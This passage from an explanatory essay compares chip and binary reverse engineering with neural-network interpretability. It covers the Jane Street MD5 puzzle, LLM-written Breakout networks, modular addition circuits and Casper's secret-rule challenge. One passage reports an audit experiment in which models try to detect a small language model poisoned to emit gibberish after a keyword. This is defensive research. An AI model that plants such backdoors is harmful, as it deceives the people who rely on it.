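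DANA's main clue, which units share sources or destinations, is also missing. All 3,072 neurons in an MLP of GPT-2 Small read the same 768 numbers and write to the same 768, so grouping them by this clue would put them all in one group. State machines have no counterpart within a single run of a transformer, which contains no loops. Recurrent networks do pass a state from one step to the next, and in 2018 Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav extracted small state machines from recurrent networks that had learned simple artificial languages.

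### Grouping neurons by connectivity

One netlist method does carry over, because it can use the strength of connections. Several of the tools that Karadağ and colleagues review assume that gates have more connections within a module than between modules, and one looks for groups with a low normalised cut. For two groups $A$ and $B$, this is

$$\text{Ncut}(A,B) = \frac{\text{cut}(A,B)}{\text{vol}(A)} + \frac{\text{cut}(A,B)}{\text{vol}(B)}$$

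Here $\text{cut}(A,B)$ is the total strength of the connections between the groups, and $\text{vol}(A)$ is the sum of the connection strengths of every unit in $A$, so connections inside the group count twice. If the connections inside each group total 10 and those between the groups total 1, each volume is 21 and the normalised cut is 2/21, or about 0.1. If those between the groups total 10 instead, each volume is 30 and the normalised cut is 20/30, or about 0.67. Without dividing by volume, a tool could get a low score by splitting off a single gate with few wires.

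Filan, Casper and colleagues applied this measure to neural networks in *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), using the size of each weight as the strength of the connection. Trained networks usually divided into groups of neurons more cleanly than untrained ones, and often more cleanly than random networks with the same distribution of weights. Hod, Filan and colleagues then found that groups identified from the weights alone tended to matter more to the network's performance, or to respond to more similar features, than random groups did.

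So researchers can find some modular structure in the weights of these networks without running them. But the tests mainly used image classifiers and other fairly small networks, and they don't show what each group of neurons computes. The method also puts each neuron in exactly one group, which is wrong for a neuron that takes part in several computations. In transformers, the weights also depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates for the residual stream, so the groups may depend on it too.

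Grouping a neural network's components by connectivity is therefore partly analogous to grouping the gates in a netlist. A chip analyst can then check what each group computes, often with a proof, but there is no general way to do this for neural networks. A transformer's organisation is closer to a netlist's than to a program binary's, but most of the methods that make netlists readable depend on gates with a few binary inputs.

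## Do the methods work on a network that was written as a program?

Neurons can act as logic gates if somebody chooses their weights by hand. For example, ReLU(a + b − 1) is an AND gate for inputs of 0 and 1. Networks built this way can help explain why analysts' methods work poorly on trained networks. The obstacle could be the form of a network, which has matrices and activation functions instead of instructions, or it could be what training puts into the weights. If the methods succeed on a hand-written network, the form alone can't be the obstacle.

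### The MD5 puzzle

Jane Street published a puzzle in the form of a neural network that had been written as a program. The network read up to 55 characters of text and returned 0 for almost every input. Its designers built it so that nobody could find an exception by following gradients back from the output. The firm later described how one solver, a university student called Alex, worked out what the network did.

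Alex first plotted the weights of the last layer. They were whole numbers, which training hardly ever produces, so somebody must have designed the network. The layer before it contained three copies of the same 16 neurons with slightly different biases. Each of the 16 neurons handles one byte. For a byte with value $v$, the two layers together calculate

$$\text{ReLU}(v-x-1) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(v-x) + \text{ReLU}(v-x+1)$$

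where $x$ is the required value of that byte, stored in the biases. For whole numbers, the result is 1 if $v$ equals $x$ and 0 otherwise. Here are three cases with $x = 5$:

| $v$ | ReLU($v$ − 6) | ReLU($v$ − 5) | ReLU($v$ − 4) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 − 0 + 1 = 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 − 4 + 3 = 0 |

The output neuron adds the results for all 16 bytes and subtracts 15, so it returns 1 only if every byte matches. Alex had found the equivalent of Photoshop's serial-number check. He knew which 16 bytes the network checked for, but not how it calculated them from the text.

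That calculation took up most of about 2,500 layers, and hours of tracing connections by hand led nowhere. Alex then translated the network into an integer linear program, a set of conditions on whole numbers that a solver can search. The solver ran without finishing, so he simplified the network:

- In about 1,500 layers, some 80% of the nodes only passed a value on. He merged each of them with the node it copied.
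- If all the weights into a node were positive, its sum could not be negative (given a bias of at least 0), so its ReLU did nothing. He connected its inputs directly to the next layer.
- If two nodes in a layer had identical inputs, he kept only one.

Repeating these and similar steps reduced about 2 million nodes to 75,000 without changing what the network computed. Decompilers simplify code in much the same way, by replacing copies with the original value and merging duplicate calculations.

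The solver still didn't finish. Alex then used bound propagation to narrow the range of values each node could take, and found that many nodes could only be 0 or 1. This let him switch to a SAT solver, which searches for true-or-false values that satisfy a set of conditions. In a day, it reduced the problem from 200,000 variables to 20,000, but then it stopped making progress.

Alex made progress again by asking how somebody would design such a puzzle. A solver would probably have cracked a network with random weights, so he suspected a function that is deliberately hard to reverse. Hash functions, which turn a text into a short value of fixed length, are the standard example. The layer widths also repeated exactly, in 32 blocks of 48 layers, and according to ChatGPT, common hash functions work in 32 blocks. This was a loose clue, since programmers usually describe MD5, an old hash function,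 as 64 steps. To test the idea, Alex ran the network on some text, calculated several hashes of the same text with ordinary software, and found that only the MD5 hash matched the bytes that reached the equality test.

One of the analysts Votipka and colleagues observed had identified Blowfish the same way. Once Alex had recognised the code, he no longer needed to read it, as with a FLIRT match.

But the network computed MD5 incorrectly for texts longer than 32 characters. Alex had the language model Gemini write an ordinary MD5 program, then searched the network for neurons whose values matched the program's variables. He followed a long input through these neurons and traced the error to the first seven layers, which store the length of the text in four bytes. A text of 48 characters has 384 bits, so the bytes should be 128, 1, 0, 0, because 384 = 128 + 1 · 256. The network stored 384, 0,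 0, 0 instead. Jane Street told him that the bug was an accident, and it didn't help him reverse the hash.

The puzzle's text and code contained hints that the answer was two English words. Alex had already tried pairs from a list of 10,000 common words. With a longer list, he found a pair with the right hash.

Nearly all of this was ordinary analyst practice: starting from the final comparison, simplifying, using a solver, recognising a known algorithm and comparing the network with a reference program. Alex didn't need a sparse autoencoder to find meaningful units because the neurons already held bits and bytes. Jane Street had also wanted the puzzle to be solvable, but there is no guarantee that an unknown network can be solved.

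### Networks written by a language model

In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra can write the weights of small networks directly, without training them or running any code. One of these networks scored 517 on a simplified version of the video game Breakout, while a network of the same design that the group had trained scored 25. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute repeated the experiment in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) and got scores of 514, 550 and 307. They suspect that the MIT group's trained network was poorly tuned, since other researchers have trained networks that score far higher on Breakout.

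Astra wrote networks for a mirrored version of the game that exists nowhere else, and they did as well as its networks for the original game. Its standard network scored 0.5 on the mirrored version, so Astra wasn't just recalling a network it had seen.

Goworek and colleagues then tested whether two agents, one running Claude Opus 5.5 and the other Astra, could turn the written network back into a program. They gave the agents the network's weights and the rules of the game. The agents could analyse the weights with Python but had instructions not to run the network or simulate the game. Each produced a Python program within about six minutes, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested.

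The agents also agreed on how the network works. Two neurons track which way the ball is moving, four predict the column where it will land, and the second layer moves the paddle there. Nothing in the network depends on the bricks. This matches the design Astra described when it wrote the weights.

The network was easy to read partly because only 815 of its 20,486 weights are nonzero and it uses only 6 of the 32 neurons in its first layer. It also helped that the weights into the second layer are in the hundreds, which makes that layer's neurons effectively either off or fully on, so an agent can translate each into an `if`. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model whose own Breakout networks score only about 31, also decompiled Astra's network without a mismatch. The method reproduced mistakes as well. Programs decompiled from three weaker networks, one of which scored a single point, matched those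 networks in every state tested.

These results are preliminary. The study was a three-day sprint, Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote most of its code, and nobody has independently reviewed that code. A match in 49,189 states is also weaker than a proof for every possible state, though the network's simple structure makes a hidden exception unlikely.

### The same models on trained networks

The MIT researchers also reported that Astra could tell from a trained network's weights which game the network played. Goworek and colleagues confirmed this for four familiar games, with Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each answering correctly 12 times out of 12. When they shuffled the weights within each matrix, both models did no better than chance.

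However, most of the information came from the first layer. Each weight there corresponds to a known square of the board and a known kind of object, such as an obstacle or a reward. If a kind of object never appears on a square during training, the weights for that object on that square keep their small initial values. A plot of the weights' sizes therefore shows where objects appear in the game, as the blogger Sean Goedecke pointed out.

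To test whether Astra could read more than this, Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three other games. In their version of Whac-A-Mole, the player walks to a mole and hits it by choosing "do nothing". Astra found all nine holes and named the game, but wrongly described the player as catching moles by stepping on them. In another game, the player controls a falling asteroid while a spaceship fires at it. Astra correctly described an object that moves down past hazards to a target on the bottom row, but did not identify the ship as the source of the hazards. It did better on the third, a shooting game, where in one run out of three it used the fact that the player never leaves the middle row to infer that "up" and "down" must fire shots.

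This contrasts sharply with the result on the written network, but the comparison isn't fair. The agents that decompiled Breakout had Python and the rules of the game, while Astra read the trained networks without tools and had to work out the rules itself.

*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* found a similar limit in Claude Opus 5.5, using image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters. Claude correctly inferred from one network's weights that training had stopped after about three updates. It also recognised networks trained on CIFAR-10, a public image dataset with ten classes, and noticed that four of the ten outputs belonged together. Those four were vehicles and the other six were animals.

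The paper then renumbered the outputs. The model still found the right group of four, but it named the classes in CIFAR-10's usual order, so all its interpretations of class pairs were wrong. It also mistook networks trained on photographs of fast food for CIFAR-10 networks. Binary analysts rely on expectations too, but they usually test a guess before accepting it.

Critics have raised similar doubts about the MIT report. According to Goworek and colleagues, Matthew Honnibal objected that only three of its experiments used raw weights alone, while the experiments on language models also used Python. In the most publicised of these, Astra edited 0.016% of a small language model's weights and raised the model's score on a maths test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Curtis Pyke attributed the gain to stopping the model from repeating itself rather than to better mathematics. The Oxford researcher Fazl Barez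 suggests in Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* that Astra probably learned these abilities from earlier experiments by people in its training data.

The MIT researchers hoped that models could audit a network without running it. Goworek and colleagues tried this with pairs of language models, one of which they had trained to produce gibberish after a certain keyword. When they mixed the poisoned examples in throughout training, Astra picked the poisoned model in all ten runs. It noticed that the model's values for some rare tokens had changed from their initial ones, probably because those tokens occurred in the gibberish. When the poisoned examples came only at the end, it was right in seven of ten runs, which could easily be chance. It never found the keyword or described what the poisoned model did. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) reached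 a similar conclusion with 42 tasks. The best agents could read small networks and write simple controllers, but could not yet repair language models or tell an impossible edit from a difficult one.

### How a trained network adds

Researchers have explained some trained networks much more thoroughly, using activations and interventions as well as weights. The best-known example is the modular addition network that Nanda, Chan and colleagues analysed in 2023. This one-layer transformer takes two whole numbers $a$ and $b$ from 0 to 112 and returns the remainder when their sum is divided by 113.

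The network represents each number as an angle, like an hour on a clock face with 113 hours. It stores the sine and cosine of the angle and combines them using identities such as

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

It then gives each possible answer $c$ a score that is approximately proportional to

$$\sum_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

For the right answer, $a+b-c$ is 0 or 113, so every cosine is 1. A single frequency $k$ would make the choice fragile, because some wrong answer would always score 0.998. The network uses five frequencies, and a wrong answer that scores close to 1 on one usually scores much lower on another. When the researchers kept only these five frequencies in the scores, the network's performance improved.

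Although this explanation covers the whole task, Zhong, Liu and colleagues reported later in 2023 that some networks add by a different method, which they called the pizza algorithm. It takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the clock. On an ordinary clock, 9 + 5 and 8 + 6 both come to 2 o'clock, and both midpoints lie in the direction of 7. For 1 + 1, which also comes to 2, the midpoint is at 1, directly opposite 7. The midpoints of all pairs with the same answer lie on one line through the centre. The method fails for 10 + 4 because these hours are opposite each other and their midpoint is the centre, so the network has to rely on another frequency. Small changes in the training settings could determine which algorithm a network learned, and some networks used both.

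In 2025, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues disputed this. They compared the representations in hundreds of trained networks and argued that the supposedly different designs learn the same algorithm. Whether two calculations count as the same algorithm can depend on the definition in software too, but a programmer can at least point to the code for each. Nanda and colleagues, by contrast, had not explained neuron by neuron how the network multiplies the sines and cosines. In 2024, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues offered such an explanation for networks that use the pizza algorithm. They found that each neuron contributes a small piece to an approximate integral.

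### A secret rule

In 2023, Stephen Casper set a test closer to Jane Street's. He trained two small networks on data labelled by secret rules and challenged other researchers to find the rules. The first network sorted images of handwritten digits into two classes. Two researchers solved that challenge and later solved the second.

The first network compares each image with a particular picture of a 1. It puts an image in one class if it is very similar to either this picture or its negative, and in the other class if it falls in between. Of 200 neurons in one layer, 48 respond to the picture, 31 respond to its negative, and the other 121 appear to do nothing. The solvers first tried to confirm this by setting neurons to 0, but the 31 neurons that respond to the negative are normally below 0, so this activated them. Setting each neuron to its lowest value instead gave the expected results.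 Casper confirmed their solution.

Their rule gave the same answer as the network for 96.2% of images. The network matched the true labels for only 95.6%, so the disagreements are probably the network's mistakes. That was good enough for Casper's challenge, which asked for the rule behind the labels, but a decompiler also has to reproduce mistakes, as the Python versions of the weak Breakout networks did.

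### What the contrast isolates

The MD5 and Breakout networks show that an analyst's methods can work on a program even when it takes the form of a network. Both consist of matrices and ReLUs and have no jumps, and the MD5 network had about 2 million nodes. The addition network and Casper's challenge show that trained networks can sometimes be understood too, although the explanations are less exact and took researchers a lot of work.

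Training may not be the cause of the remaining difficulty, because the written networks also differ from trained ones in other ways. Most of their weights are zero, each neuron has one purpose, and the values are mostly whole numbers or on/off values. Dense connections may be a large part of the problem, since Gao, Rajaram and colleagues' trained sparse transformers had much smaller circuits than ordinary trained ones.

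The tasks differ too. Astra could write a good Breakout network because a few rules are enough to play well. When Goworek and colleagues asked it for a network that recognises handwritten digits, its three attempts averaged 49.6% accuracy. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit achieved 82.0%, and a trained network achieved 96.7%. Perhaps nobody can write a short program that recognises digits as well as the trained network. If so, even a perfect decompiler could not produce such a program from the network's weights. People use trained networks mostly for tasks like digit recognition, so networks written as programs are unrepresentative of them.

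Some researchers think trained networks are tidier than most of the field believes. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi reports an estimate by Nick Cammarata of Goodfire that about 90% of the neuron responses examined in Qwen3-32B, a large language model, have one main job. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative responses separately. If he is right, training leaves more readable units than the work on superposition suggested. But thezvi thinks some of the enthusiasm is excessive and warns against comparing the 90% directly with an earlier figure of 1.7%.

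A fairer test would be to train a network of the same size to copy the moves of Astra's Breakout network, then give both to the same agents with the same tools. The two would have nearly identical behaviour and the same architecture, so any difference in how hard they were to reverse engineer would come from how training arranged the weights. Even a clear result would apply only to networks with 20,486 weights, and GPT-2 Small has about 6,000 times as many.
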